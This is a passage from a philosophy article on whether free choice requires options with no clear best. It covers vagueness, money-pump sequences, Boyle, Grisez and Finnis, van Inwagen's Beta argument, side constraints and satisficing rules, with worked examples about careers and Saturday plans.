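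### Ignorance and vagueness

All of this assumes that there is no hidden fact about which option is better, but there may be one. Suppose the correct weight for pay is 45 per cent, but nobody can find this out. The orchestra is then better than the law firm, and a person who might take either does not know the ranking. Ignorance counts as a constraint in the model, so an unconstrained maximiser would know the ranking, join the orchestra and have no free choice.

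Against this, Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, points to choices in which the agent has final authority. When you judge which of two ice creams tastes better to you now, or which of two pains hurts less, you are not missing any information, yet you may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. People do not have this authority over choices between careers, but she argues that practical certainty is enough there. On the way to work, you can be so sure you turned off the kitchen lights that going back to check would be irrational. You could be just as sure that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. She admits that these considerations are not conclusive. The argument from taste is the stronger of the two, but it covers only matters on which a person can't easily be wrong, which excludes most important decisions.

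Vagueness offers another explanation, and Rabinowicz notes that it threatens the small-improvement test. It could be definite that A is better than B, B is better than A, or they are equally good, but indefinite which. A-plus could then be definitely better than A without being definitely better than B, the pattern that was supposed to rule out a tie.

Elson develops this into a view of choice that he calls indeterminist rationalism. In the job example, each weight for pay from 40 to 60 per cent gives a complete ranking, and no fact determines which ranking is correct. "There is a complete ranking" is true on every weighting, just as "some exact number of hairs is the minimum for not being bald" is true however we make "bald" precise. Elson thinks that either job is acceptable, since a critic could not truly say that the other was definitely the one to take.

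On every weighting except an even split, exactly one job is best, so this agent, which might take either, fails to maximise on that weighting. Yet neither choice would definitely be a mistake. The four claims from the earlier argument are still inconsistent on each precise ranking, and the agent has a free choice only because it is unsettled which ranking applies.

Chang objects that if hard choices were only vague, it would always be rational to settle them arbitrarily, and they would no longer be hard. Elson answers with a different kind of vague choice, in which someone has to pick out the shortest tall man in a crowded room and every extra millimetre of height costs £1. People would hesitate for some time, then settle on a man no better suited than the first they could have chosen. Elson takes this to show that vagueness can make people stop and think. That explains some hesitation, but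 puzzlement over where "tall" begins seems unlike the distress of having to choose between two lives.

If Elson is right about vagueness, we can learn less about agency from incomparable options than Raz supposed. Raz contrasted a *rationalist* picture, on which people normally do what they believe the strongest reasons support, with a *classical* one, on which reasons make several options eligible and people choose among them. He thought incomparability was too common for the rationalist picture to be right. Sen's weak maximiser fits the classical picture. Elson keeps the rationalist one and adds that it is often indeterminate what the strongest reasons support.

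He also outlines a more modest way to shape one's own reasons. If reasons come from desires, as many followers of Hume believe, a person can change their reasons by changing what they want, for instance by seeing a therapist. When it is indeterminate which job the person has most reason to take, it is permissible for them to see a therapist who strengthens their desire for either one. This method works through ordinary causes and may fail to produce the intended desire. For example, someone who studies factory farming in order to want to be vegan may instead get used to it.

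### Losing by a series of free choices

An agent that may take any maximal option at each step can end up worse off than it started. Suppose it has the legal job, A, and the orchestra offers it a place, B. Neither is better, so it may switch. The law firm then offers to take it back at a lower salary, A-minus. On the two extreme weightings, A-minus scores 48 and 57, and B scores 58 and 52. Neither is better, so it may switch again. It now has A-minus, which is worse than A on every weighting, although it never took an option when a better one was available. If it tossed a fair coin over each offer, it would end up with A-minus a quarter of the time.

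An agent whose options tied could not lose in this way. If A and B were equally good, A-minus would be worse than B, so the agent would refuse the second switch. Philosophers have therefore used such sequences to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Rabinowicz, who describes one in a note, treats the pattern only as a possible sign that a person has no settled disposition to choose between the options, because a change of preference or irrationality could also produce it.

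The loss is limited if the agent keeps alternating between the same place in the orchestra and ever worse legal jobs. It must stop when the lawyer's pay drops to 66, because the orchestra job is then better on every weighting. But if each new offer from either employer lowers the pay for that kind of job, the agent can keep switching until no pay is left to lose.

The argument's strength also depends on whether the time between switches counts. Someone who returns to the law firm after ten happy years in the orchestra has had experiences that someone who never left has not, and their lives as a whole may be incomparable. The argument is strongest when the switches come quickly and only the final job matters.

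An agent that sees both offers coming can protect itself by comparing whole paths. The path through B to A-minus ends in something worse than staying with A, so it is not maximal, and the agent can plan to avoid it. Once in the orchestra, though, the agent will find that A-minus is no worse than what it has, so it has to stick to its plan anyway. Decision theorists call this *resolute choice*. Chang distinguishes resolute choice from commitment in her sense, which need not depend on the past and does not bind a person in the future. Someone who commits to music can have doubts and commit to financial security the next day. Commitment therefore gives a person a reason to prefer one job at any one moment, but does not by itself prevent the loss.

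An agent could prevent this by settling permanently on a single weighting. If it always gave pay a weight of 45 per cent, it would join the orchestra and refuse to go back for A-minus. But it would then have a complete ordering, so it would have no free choices unless two options tied.

A less drastic reply is that the agent should refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. To follow this rule, the agent has to remember its past options but doesn't have to predict future ones. If it has turned down A for the orchestra, it may not accept A-minus, so it can't complete the losing sequence. The agent's ordering remains incomplete, and some of its choices remain free.

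The table shows an agent that starts with A and receives four offers in turn. B-minus is the same place in the orchestra with pay of 35.

| Offer | What the agent has | Open without the rule | Open with the rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A or B | A or B | Takes B |
| A-minus | B | B or A-minus | B | Keeps B |
| A-plus | B | B or A-plus | B or A-plus | Takes A-plus |
| B-minus | A-plus | A-plus or B-minus | A-plus | Keeps A-plus |

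The rule reduces the agent's free choices along this path from four to two. Each time the agent turns down an option, it also rules out every worse option, so its past choices restrict its later ones even though its values have not changed.

The rule is a constraint in the model's sense, because it keeps A-minus out of C(s) when the ordering does not. We could instead build the history into the states, and rank "at the law firm for less, after giving up a better salary there" below "in the orchestra". That would leave the agent unconstrained, but only by changing its values.

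Either way, two musicians with the same job, values and offer may be permitted different choices. One who gave up A to join the orchestra must refuse A-minus, while one who has always been a musician may accept it. A defender of the rule can say that only the first musician would complete a losing sequence by accepting. That defense is less convincing if the orchestra closes and the only jobs left are A-minus and teaching. Neither is better and A is no longer available, but the rule still requires the first musician, a former lawyer, to teach. If the teaching job disappears too, leaving A-minus or unemployment, the rule forbids both and needs an exception.

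## Arguments that free choice needs options with no clear best

Philosophers have reached conclusions close to the formal result without first assuming that people maximise. Joseph Boyle, Germain Grisez and John Finnis argue that when one option is clearly better than the rest, a person has no reason to choose anything else. Peter van Inwagen argues that the person is then unable to choose anything else.

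### Reasons and the greater good

Boyle, Grisez and Finnis developed the New Natural Law theory of ethics. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987), they say that perhaps its most important assumption about human beings is that people can make free choices. They hold that every such choice is ultimately made for the sake of a *basic good*, which is a reason for acting that needs no further reason. Someone might enter a contest to win money, want the money to pay for medicine, and want the medicine to stay healthy. The explanation can stop there because health is a basic good. Other basic goods listed in Koons's *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* include knowledge, play, friendship and aesthetic experience.

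Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, restate their argument about free choice, which has roughly these steps:

1. When people choose for reasons, they choose an option for the benefits it promises.
2. If one option is *unqualifiedly* better than another, it promises every benefit that the other does, and more.
3. So a person has every reason to take the better option that they have to take the lesser one, and at least one extra reason.
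4. So they have no reason to take the lesser option instead, and cannot rationally choose it.
5. A morally significant free choice is between options that a person could rationally choose. So nobody has such a choice when one option is unqualifiedly better than all the others.

If a law firm offers someone the same job at two different salaries, the person has nothing to decide, because every reason to take the lower salary is also a reason to take the higher one. If the alternative to the law job is a place in an orchestra, which pays less but is more satisfying, each job has an attraction that the other lacks, and the person has a real choice. Boyle and colleagues call such options incommensurable. As Koons points out, they mean that reason cannot rank the options by value.

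We can express this in the model by letting x ≽ y mean that x promises every benefit that y promises. This ordering is transitive but very incomplete. If no two options promise exactly the same benefits, a maximising agent has a free choice only when no option includes the benefits of all the others. The model stipulates that the agent maximises. Boyle and colleagues explain that someone who acts for reasons would do so when one option includes the benefits of all the others, because the others have then lost their appeal.

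The second step is the most doubtful. Boyle and colleagues think it follows from the logic of comparing goods, and it does hold when the options offer different amounts of the same thing, since ten pounds includes five pounds. But one option may be better than another without including everything good about it. Suppose the law firm scores 80 for pay and 50 for satisfaction, and the orchestra scores 40 and 70. If every reasonable weighting gives pay between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, the law firm is better on all of them. But the orchestra is more satisfying, so the person still has a reason to join it, even though other reasons outweigh that one.

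Boyle and colleagues would say that the law firm is not *unqualifiedly* better in this case. That reply defends the second step, but it limits the conclusion to cases where one option has all the benefits of the others. To show that free choice needs options that cannot be ranked, they must also show that one option can outweigh another only if it has all of the other's benefits.

### A problem for consequentialism

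Boyle and colleagues use the argument against consequentialism. They say a consequentialist rule must guide someone who could rationally choose either of two options, and must do so by identifying the option that promises more good or less harm. They argue that no rule can do both. If one option is better without qualification, the person no longer has a reason to choose the other, so there is no choice left to guide. If the person still has reasons for both options, neither is better without qualification, and the rule gives no guidance.

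One of Boyle and colleagues' examples is nuclear deterrence. Some consequentialists have argued that the American policy was right, and others that it was wrong. Each side says that its reasons outweigh the other's. But neither shows that its preferred policy has every advantage of the alternative, so by Boyle and colleagues' standard neither has identified a greater good.

A consequentialist could reply that comparing options guides people who do not yet know which is better. Two policies may both look attractive until someone works out their consequences. Boyle and colleagues accept this reasoning as a first step in deliberation. Someone looking for a house, for instance, can rule out one that is smaller, more expensive and further from work than another. But Boyle and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy consequentialists, because consequentialism would then only rule out options and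 never tell anyone which of two rationally appealing options to take.

This more modest theory would still be useful, since people often don't know which option is better. Oddly, though, if nobody can rationally choose what they know to be the lesser good, only choices that people make out of ignorance or emotion can count as wrong under the theory.

### Jane's second house

Robert McKim and Peter Simpson objected in 1988 that people plainly do choose what they believe to be the lesser good. Their example is Jane, a utilitarian who can spend some money either on a second house or on helping poor people abroad. She judges that giving the money away would do more good, but she wants the house and buys it.

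In their 1990 reply, Boyle and colleagues say that Jane can set reason aside and follow an urge to buy the house. Grisez had earlier called it debatable whether anyone could deliberately follow a feeling without finding some rational ground for it, but the three authors now concede that people can. So in their view Jane can choose what she judges to be unqualifiedly worse, but she cannot choose it for a reason.

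Jane may have a reason to choose the house, since it might allow family holidays that bring her closer to her husband and children. Feeding strangers does not provide that benefit, so Boyle and colleagues conclude that giving the money away is not unqualifiedly better, and that this is why Jane has a choice.

Their argument therefore fits whatever Jane does. If she buys the house for a reason, the options were incommensurable, and if she buys it for no reason, she acted on emotion. Examples like this cannot refute the argument, but largely because "unqualifiedly better" applies to so few pairs of options. Many people would say that saving strangers from starvation is better than having family holidays, while agreeing that the holidays have some merit.

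McKim and Simpson also suggested that Jane can see her options from different points of view. Giving the money away is best from the point of view of impartial benevolence, and buying the house is best from a selfish one. Boyle and colleagues reply that if neither point of view ranks above the other, McKim and Simpson agree with them that Jane is choosing between incommensurable options.

If the moral point of view ranks higher, McKim and Simpson have to explain why. A consequentialist reason would persuade only someone who had already adopted that point of view, so it could not persuade Jane to adopt it. Any other kind of reason would make her most basic choice depend on a non-consequentialist norm. This is a good reply to the idea of separate points of view, but consequentialists don't need that idea. They can say that the strangers' lives outweigh Jane's holidays, and then the question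 is again whether one good can outweigh another without including it.

### Whether basic goods are comparable

Koons accepts that reason cannot rank every pair of options, but he rejects the much stronger claim that it can never rank options by their value when they offer different kinds of good. Any rational person, he argues, can see that saving a child's life is better than some trivial amount of play, even though saving the child does not include the fun of playing. Finnis extends the claim Koons rejects to options within a single basic good. A holiday at the beach and one in the mountains are incommensurable, he says, because each appeals to us in a way that the other does not.

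Koons proposes that a nearly perfect example of one good is better than a marginal example of another. He compares three lives. In the first, a person does only what they excel at. In the second, they excel at many things but do others badly. In the third, they deliberately avoid everything they could excel at. The first two may be incomparable, but both are better than the third, even if the person in the third is slightly better at a few activities.

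The New Natural Law theorists allow people to rank options by their feelings or their earlier commitments. In *Free Choice* (1976), Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen wrote that when people choose, they experience themselves as "making commensurable what was not commensurable". This resembles Chang's view that a commitment can create a reason. Koons objects that the new ranking lasts only until the person chooses differently, so it gives them no reason to keep to their commitments. He thinks feelings don't help either, because at best they add another good that reason cannot compare with the rest.

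If Koons is right, options that reason cannot rank are less common than the theory implies. Free choice could still require such options, but this suggests that people make fewer free choices. Koons therefore also reconstructs and examines the argument that freedom requires incomparable options. Its first premise is that a free agent must be able to take either of two options in exactly the same circumstances, including how good each option seems. Its second is that an agent can take an option only if doing so would make rational sense. Taking an option that seems worse would not make sense, and exact ties are rare, so free agents must often face incomparable options.

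His first objection is that free choices may themselves be rare. The philosopher Robert Kane thinks that people make only a few free choices, the ones that shape their lives, and that they are responsible for their other choices because those come from a character they helped to form. Koons notes that anyone who accepts this view can no longer support free will by appealing to our everyday experience of choosing.

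The argument also depends on how good the options *seem*. Someone may have a free choice only because they do not know that one option is better. If so, a person with more knowledge would have fewer free choices, and the existence of free choice would not show that the goods themselves are incomparable.

Koons's third objection concerns risk. Suppose that an evening at a friend's house is better than the cinema, which is better than staying at home with a book, but that there is no measure of how much better. The friend may be out, in which case the evening will end with the book. The ranking does not determine whether to take that chance or go to the cinema. Koons infers that if values cannot be measured, every risky choice involves incomparable options. That is too strong, because a gamble between the friend's house and the cinema is clearly better than the certainty of the book. But many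 risky choices are like the choice between visiting the friend, who may be out, and going to the cinema. Koons adds that stopping deliberation is always risky, because further thought might reveal something important. So even people who can rank every outcome may be free to decide when to stop thinking.

Finally, people may be free because they could have seen their options differently. Someone who joins the law firm while thinking about the salary could have thought about the music, and the orchestra might then have seemed better. This moves the free choice to the earlier point when the person directs their attention. But if one way of thinking about the two jobs was clearly best, then by the original argument the person had no free choice about that either.

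### Van Inwagen's argument

In "When Is the Will Free?" (1989), van Inwagen argues that people rarely have free will, by which he means being able to do something other than what they actually do. He is an incompatibilist, meaning that he thinks nobody could do otherwise if the past and the laws of nature determined everything. His argument uses a rule of inference that he calls Beta. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, set it out as follows. Let Np mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. The rule is:

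From Np and N(if p, then q), infer Nq.

For example, suppose a storm has closed the airport, and a flight will not leave if the airport is closed. If nobody has a choice about either of these facts, nobody has a choice about the flight not leaving. The argument for incompatibilism has the same form. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature imply everything that anyone does. Nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, so nobody has a choice about what they do.

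Van Inwagen then applies a version of the rule to one person at one time. Suppose someone thinks it would be indefensible to spread lies about a colleague.

1. The person now has no choice about regarding the act as indefensible.
2. The person now has no choice about the fact that, if they regard it as indefensible, they will not do it.
3. So the person now has no choice about not doing it.

Van Inwagen supports the second step with a statement he considers a necessary truth. If a person regards an act as indefensible, has no desire to do it, sees no objection to not doing it, and can't get any more relevant information, they will not do it. He makes similar arguments about two other situations. In one, a man called Nightingale is anxiously waiting for a phone call and has no desire at all to ignore it when it comes. In the other, someone answers a ringing phone without thinking, because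 that is obviously the thing to do. Van Inwagen concludes that neither of them is able to let the phone ring.

This leaves three kinds of case in which a person might be free: choices between interchangeable options (as for Buridan's ass), conflicts between duty and inclination, and choices between incommensurable values. The first kind is doubtful. Speaks (2009), in *The scope of free will*, reads van Inwagen as denying that we have a choice between interchangeable options, apparently because we have no basis for choosing one over another. Fischer and Ravizza add in a note that conflicts between duty, desire and values may be at least as common as the cases in which van Inwagen thinks we are not free.

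In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen describes a weaker and a stronger version of his conclusion. The weaker version is that people can't do B if they see every reason to do A and no reason to do B. This is close to Boyle and colleagues' case, in which one option has all the advantages. The stronger version is that people can't do B if the reasons for A seem to them clearly and decisively stronger, even if B has something in its favour. So if the law firm now seems clearly better overall, but the orchestra is still more satisfying, Boyle and colleagues think the person has a free choice, but van Inwagen thinks they don't.

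Beta also shows what must be added to the formal result to imply that a maximiser is *unable* to take any other option. It is a necessary truth that if b is the only best option and the agent maximises, the agent takes b, and nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. If the agent also has no choice about how it ranks its options or about maximising, two uses of Beta imply that it has no choice about taking b. The definitions leave open whether the agent has a choice about maximising.

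Beta has a well-known counterexample. Suppose that nobody tosses a certain coin, although someone could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody could have made sure that it landed heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about the coin not landing tails. Beta then implies that nobody had a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails. But someone did have a choice about that, because they could have tossed the coin.

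We can repair the rule by saying that people have no choice about a fact only if nothing they could do *might* have made it false. A toss might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. But the repair makes van Inwagen's second step harder to defend, because he now has to show that nothing the person could do might lead them to spread the lies while regarding this as indefensible.

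### From "will not" to "cannot"

Fischer and Ravizza first argue that incompatibilists do not need Beta, because they can rely on a different argument with two principles. The first is that people cannot do something if their doing it would mean that the past had been different. The second is that they cannot do something if it would mean that the laws of nature were different. If determinism is true, doing anything other than what one actually does would require one or the other. The argument does not depend on any claim about what follows from having no choice, so someone can accept it and reject van Inwagen's conclusion about ordinary decisions. It does not show that Beta is invalid, and Fischer and Ravizza think there may be no easy way to prove or disprove the rule.

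Their main objection is to the second step. They distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse:

- It is impossible for someone to do an act while having no desire to do it.
- If someone has no desire to do an act, it is impossible for them to do it.

The first claim is plausible, because an action seems to require some motive, but the second does not follow from it. Nobody can sit and stand at the same time, but a person who is sitting can still stand up. Similarly, someone who has no desire to do an act may be able to acquire one and then act on it.

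Nightingale, for example, might wonder whether he is free to ignore the phone. This could make him want to prove that he is, so he might let it ring five times before answering. Fischer and Ravizza hold that he can refrain from answering immediately if he can produce such a desire, can try to act on it, and would succeed if he tried. They consider the objection that this describes a different situation, in which Nightingale has conflicting desires. They reply that the other situation is relevant to what he can do now, as long as he can bring it about.

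Van Inwagen could apply his argument again here. Producing a desire is also an action, and Nightingale sees no reason to do it before the doubt occurs to him. If people cannot do what they see no reason to do, he cannot produce the desire. If the doubt just happens to occur to him, he did not bring it about. Fischer and Ravizza would reply that an ability can exist without a reason to use it, but van Inwagen's argument disputes exactly this. He answered his critics in *When the will is not free* (1994), and later wrote that their arguments had not weakened his.

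The objection helps a maximiser less than it helps Nightingale. A maximising Nightingale waits if the desire to prove his freedom makes waiting the best option, and otherwise answers at once. He might be able to change his ranking, but his choice set would still have only one member unless the change produced a tie or incomparable options.

Some of the difficulty comes from the phrase "could have". In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) distinguishes two of its meanings with the example of someone who speaks at a press conference. An incautious remark could have ended another person's career in the sense that it *might* have. A speaker who knew about that person's secret bank account could have ended the career in the sense that they *were able* to. A loyal friend who knew about the account may have had the power to reveal it even if there was no chance that they would,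 because they would never consider it. The formal result implies only that there is no chance a maximising agent will take a worse option, not that the agent is unable to take one.

The philosophers Susan Wolf and Daniel Dennett seem to connect the two more closely. Wolf imagines a parent who could watch while their son was trapped in a burning building, or someone who could punch a pleasant neighbour for no reason. She suggests that a person might have to be insane even to have these abilities. Dennett similarly says that when reason makes it obvious what to do, he would have to be mad to do anything else, and since he is not mad, he cannot.

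Fischer and Ravizza reply that a person need not be crazy to be able to do something crazy, even if they would have to be crazy to do it. Not everyone who is able to drink too much is a drunkard. A motorist at a junction may be able to choose between a scenic road to her destination and a dirt track that leads through a landfill in the wrong direction. She will not take the track, but being able to take it doesn't make her any less rational. Fischer and Ravizza accept that some people cannot bring themselves to do certain things. Dennett says that he could not torture innocent people for a small sum of money, and they believe him. But this inability depends on the person and the act, and does not follow just from the act being indefensible.

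### Knowingly taking the worse option

Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can do what they regard as indefensible, and cite Augustine's account of stealing pears as a boy. He did not want the pears, and wrote that he was attracted to the theft because it was wrong, although he also enjoyed having companions in it. Their other example is Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who is disgusted by the idea of killing an old pawnbroker but kills her anyway. He later says he did it to find out whether he dared.

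The cases of Augustine and Raskolnikov contradict van Inwagen's general claim that nobody is able to do what they consider morally reprehensible. They don't contradict the statement he uses to support it, because that statement applies only to people who have no desire to do the act. Both men wanted to do what they did, so van Inwagen can treat these as cases of duty against inclination. Fischer and Ravizza use them to make a narrower point, that people can want to do an act they regard as indefensible and can act on that desire.

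A more ordinary case is a better test of van Inwagen's stronger version. Suppose a student with an exam at nine in the morning judges at midnight that the reasons for going to bed are clearly and decisively stronger than the reasons for watching another episode of a series. She watches it anyway, fully aware of what she is doing. The stronger version implies that she was not able to watch the episode, but she must have been able to, since she did.

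Van Inwagen would have to say that this never happens. Perhaps when the student pressed play, it no longer seemed clear to her that sleep was better. That may be true of some people in her situation, but we would need evidence to believe it of everyone who says they knew better at the time. If even one of them is right, the stronger version is false. The weaker version could still be true, because the student wanted to watch the episode and had some reason to.

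The example does not show that everyone who takes the better option could have taken the worse one. The next night, the same student might make the same judgement and go to bed. The first night shows that her judgement alone does not make watching impossible, but she may have been less tempted the second time, so we cannot tell from her ranking of the options alone whether she could have watched then.

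Boyle and colleagues can accept the example without changing their view, as they did with Jane. If the student watched because she would enjoy the story, the episode offered something that sleep did not. If she only followed an urge, she had no rational motive for preferring the episode. The example also doesn't affect the formal result, since the student is not a maximiser. But it does show that always knowing which option is best doesn't make someone a maximiser.

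### Responsibility when free choices are rare

Van Inwagen's conclusion is awkward for libertarians, who believe that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. McCann (1997) observes in *On When the Will is Free* that libertarians generally think most decisions are free. Van Inwagen also holds that people are morally responsible for something only if they have at some time been able to act differently. If free choices are very rare, responsibility may seem rare too.

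Van Inwagen answers that people can be responsible for the results of earlier free choices. A drunk driver who cannot swerve in time to avoid a pedestrian is still to blame, because he could have avoided driving drunk. A sober driver who could not have reacted fast enough is not to blame. In a longer example, a middle-aged politician has become unable to refuse a bribe that nobody is likely to discover. He takes one from a landlord whose building violates the safety code, and four children die in a fire there. Van Inwagen thinks the politician is responsible for their deaths if he made himself corrupt through free choices when he was young.

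Fischer and Ravizza doubt that we can trace everything people are responsible for to such choices. They imagine Betty, who grew up in a small American town and became mildly patriotic without ever thinking much about it. On a trip abroad, a foreign agent mistakes her for someone else and asks her to betray her country. She refuses at once. According to van Inwagen, she could not have agreed. Since her patriotism did not come from any earlier conflict between duty and inclination or between incommensurable values, his view implies that she is not responsible for refusing. He could say that many small conflicts must have shaped her character, but the more of these there are, the less rare free choices become.

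*Restrictivism is a Covert compatibilism* makes a related criticism of Kane's view, which also treats free choices as rare. It argues that Kane ends up holding people responsible for acts that meet only a compatibilist's conditions, which a libertarian is supposed to think are not enough. Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked van Inwagen for a "lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning that the rarity of free will was a good reason to reject incompatibilism.

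Unlike Betty, an agent that has had exactly one best option at every state of its life, and was never able to take another, has no earlier free choice, so on van Inwagen's view nothing is its fault. If it had just once been free to choose between incomparable careers, such as joining the law firm or the orchestra, it could be responsible for later consequences of that choice, even if it has had only one best option at every state since.

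## Agents that are constrained or do not maximise

Most of the agents discussed so far have been unconstrained maximisers. Suppose someone can spend Saturday helping a neighbour move house, working on a novel or practising the cello. Helping the neighbour is worth 10, and the other two options are worth 7 each. An unconstrained maximiser helps the neighbour and has no free choice. A constraint or a less demanding rule for choosing could give the agent a free choice.

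### Removing options and forbidding them

If the neighbour postpones the move, R(s) contains only the two options worth 7. They tie for best, so the maximiser now has a free choice, although the most it can achieve has fallen from 10 to 7. If instead the cello is away for repair, the remaining options are worth 10 and 7, and the maximiser still helps the neighbour.

A moral side constraint leaves an option in R(s) but forbids the agent to take it. Suppose the person has promised their partner that they will stay at home on Saturday, and helping the neighbour would be worth 10 even after we subtract the badness of breaking the promise. Someone who treats promises as side constraints will stay at home and either write or practise. Their choice set is the same as if the neighbour had postponed the move, but they are still able to help.

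The philosopher Robert Nozick thought of rights as side constraints. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, illustrates this with a case in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. If your aim were to minimise rights violations, you should kill the one. A side constraint forbids this because it limits what you yourself may do, whatever others will do as a result.

Two side constraints can together forbid every option, even if each alone permits at least one. Suppose the person has also promised the neighbour to help. The promise to the partner rules out helping, and the promise to the neighbour rules out the novel and the cello. If breaking a promise is always wrong, nothing the person can do is permissible. Nozick (1968), in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, allows that people may get into such situations through their own wrongdoing, as someone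 might by knowingly making both promises.

The person still has to spend Saturday somehow, so C(s) cannot be empty. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) discusses one response, in which the agent temporarily sets aside enough values that it can satisfy the rest. It should set aside as few as possible, but there may be several ways to do this. Here, setting aside either promise is enough. A maximiser helps the neighbour if the promise to the partner is set aside, and writes or practises if the promise to the neighbour is. If nothing determines which promise to set aside, all three options are open, one more than when the person had promised only their partner. If the values of the outcomes determine it, only helping the neighbour is open.

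### Not knowing which option is best

Ignorance is also a constraint in the model. Suppose the person knows that one of the three options is worth 10 and the others are worth 7, but not which one is worth 10. A rule to take the option they know to be best excludes nothing, so all three stay open. Brown distinguishes objective rightness, which depends on the actual outcomes, from subjective rightness, which depends on how probable the agent thinks the outcomes are. One of the three options is objectively right, but the person can't use that fact to choose.

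Maximising expected value usually leaves the agent with only one option again. If an option has probability p of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 7, its expected value is 10p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + 3p. Suppose the person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that helping the neighbour is best, 30 per cent for the novel and 20 per cent for the cello. The expected values are 8.5, 7.9 and 7.6, so a maximiser of expected value helps the neighbour without knowing which option is best.

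All three options stay open only if they are equally likely to be best, which makes each worth 8. Even then, if a few phone calls would reveal the best option but lower the value of the outcome by 1, calling first would be worth 9, so a maximiser would call.

An agent may also know all the relevant facts but lack the computing power to work out their consequences. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model this limit as a trade-off between breadth (how many individuals and relationships the agent represents separately) and depth (how many steps ahead it looks). In their example, a content moderator deals with a network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. It can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector.

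If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three people scores −0.088 and sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.297. If it looks ten steps ahead, a delayed backlash reverses the order: sanctioning all three scores −0.715 and sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.581. Sanctioning only the extremists is also better in the long run. Limiting how far the moderator looks ahead therefore changes which option it takes, but doesn't give it a free choice, because one option scores higher at either depth.

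Limited breadth can remove an option. If the moderator represents the extremists and the connector as a single unit, it can't sanction only the extremists. Greater depth and breadth can also be a problem for an agent that follows strict rules, because a plan has more ways to break a rule when the agent looks further ahead and considers more people. The agent may find that no plan is permissible.

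### What it means to maximise

The person who keeps their promise to their partner does not take the best option. But we could change the ordering so that any outcome with a broken promise ranks below any outcome without one. Helping the neighbour would then rank last, the novel and the cello would tie for best, and the same person would count as an unconstrained maximiser.

Nozick describes a way to represent almost any moral view as maximising a function. If a theory classifies actions as permissible or impermissible, the function is 1 for the permissible actions and 0 for the others, so following the theory is the same as maximising the function. Kanwal and colleagues handle strict rules similarly, by giving a value of minus infinity to any plan that breaks one.

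Nozick calls such functions "gimmicky". He thinks that showing a view maximises something is interesting only if we did not invent that thing for the purpose, though he offers no general test for this. He compares the trick to modern utility theory, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising a quantity called utility. It would be a mistake to conclude that people do everything for the sake of utility.

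Any agent trivially maximises some contrived function, such as one that gives 1 to every option in the agent's choice set and 0 to the rest. It doesn't follow that nobody has free choices. If three options are open to an agent, all three score 1 and so tie for best, but the derivation assumed that there were no ties. We can learn about an agent's freedom from the claim that it maximises only if we first fix the ordering on other grounds, such as what the agent wants or what is actually good.

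The contrived function also gives the wrong result for dilemmas. If a theory forbids every option, they all score 0, so they all maximise the function and count as permissible. Suikkanen examines more elaborate ways of rewriting theories that allow dilemmas, and objects that these rewritings either imply dilemmas where there seem to be none or rely on unsupported assumptions.

Finding one ordering that works in every situation is harder still. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) uses Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake. If there is a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take either of the smaller two, so these would have to tie. If the large piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, so it would have to rank above the medium one. No ordering of the pieces fits both cases. The guest also loses a free choice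 when somebody else takes the large piece, although the guest would never have taken that piece.

The model of states lets us treat "the medium piece when there is a bigger one" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" as different options. Dietrich and List reply that if we build the whole context into every option, we can represent any pattern of permissions as maximising, but the ordering will only repeat the permissions we started with.

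### Weighing right against wrong

Nozick's own account concerns moral views that may not maximise anything of interest. An act can have right-making features, such as saving a life, and wrong-making features, such as being a lie. It is normally impermissible if the wrong-making features outweigh the right-making ones, but it can also be impermissible because there is a better way to achieve the same good. For example, a man chasing someone he means to harm or kill asks you which way his victim went. You may lie if that is the only way to save the victim, but not if you could talk the man out of it.

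Under Nozick's principle, an act is impermissible if some alternative involves less wrong and the act's extra wrong outweighs its extra right. He rejects the stronger requirement to maximise the weight of right minus wrong, using the following numbers.

| Act | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger act | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Smaller act | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximised the difference would have to do the larger act. On Nozick's principle, the smaller act is permissible because no alternative involves less wrong. The larger act is permissible too, because it adds 50 units of right and only 49 of wrong. The principle requires people to make sure that any wrong they do is worth it, but it does not require them to do as much good as they can. If none of the options on Saturday involves any wrong, all three are permissible.

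Weighing also leaves a permissible option in some situations where absolute constraints forbid every option. In an example that Nozick credits to Judith Thomson, a train will kill 20 people if it goes straight and 40 people if it turns onto either side track. An absolute rule against letting the train kill anyone forbids all three options. Nozick tentatively treats avoiding 40 deaths as a right-making feature of going straight. This feature outweighs the 20 deaths and makes that option permissible.

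### Satisficing, personal projects and targets

The table shows how many of the Saturday options each of several rules leaves open.

| Rule | Values of the open options | Number open |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best option | 10 | 1 |
| Take any option worth at least 7 | 10, 7, 7 | 3 |
| Take any option worth at least 80 per cent of the best | 10 | 1 |
| Favour your own projects within limits | 10, 7, 7 | 3 |
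| Take any option worth between 6 and 8 | 7, 7 | 2 |

An agent that satisfices with a threshold of 7 may do any of the three things. With a threshold of 8 it would have one option, and with a threshold of 11 it would have none and would need a further rule. Not all satisficing rules use numbers. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, what counts as good enough depends on each agent's values, so two agents in the same situation may have different options.

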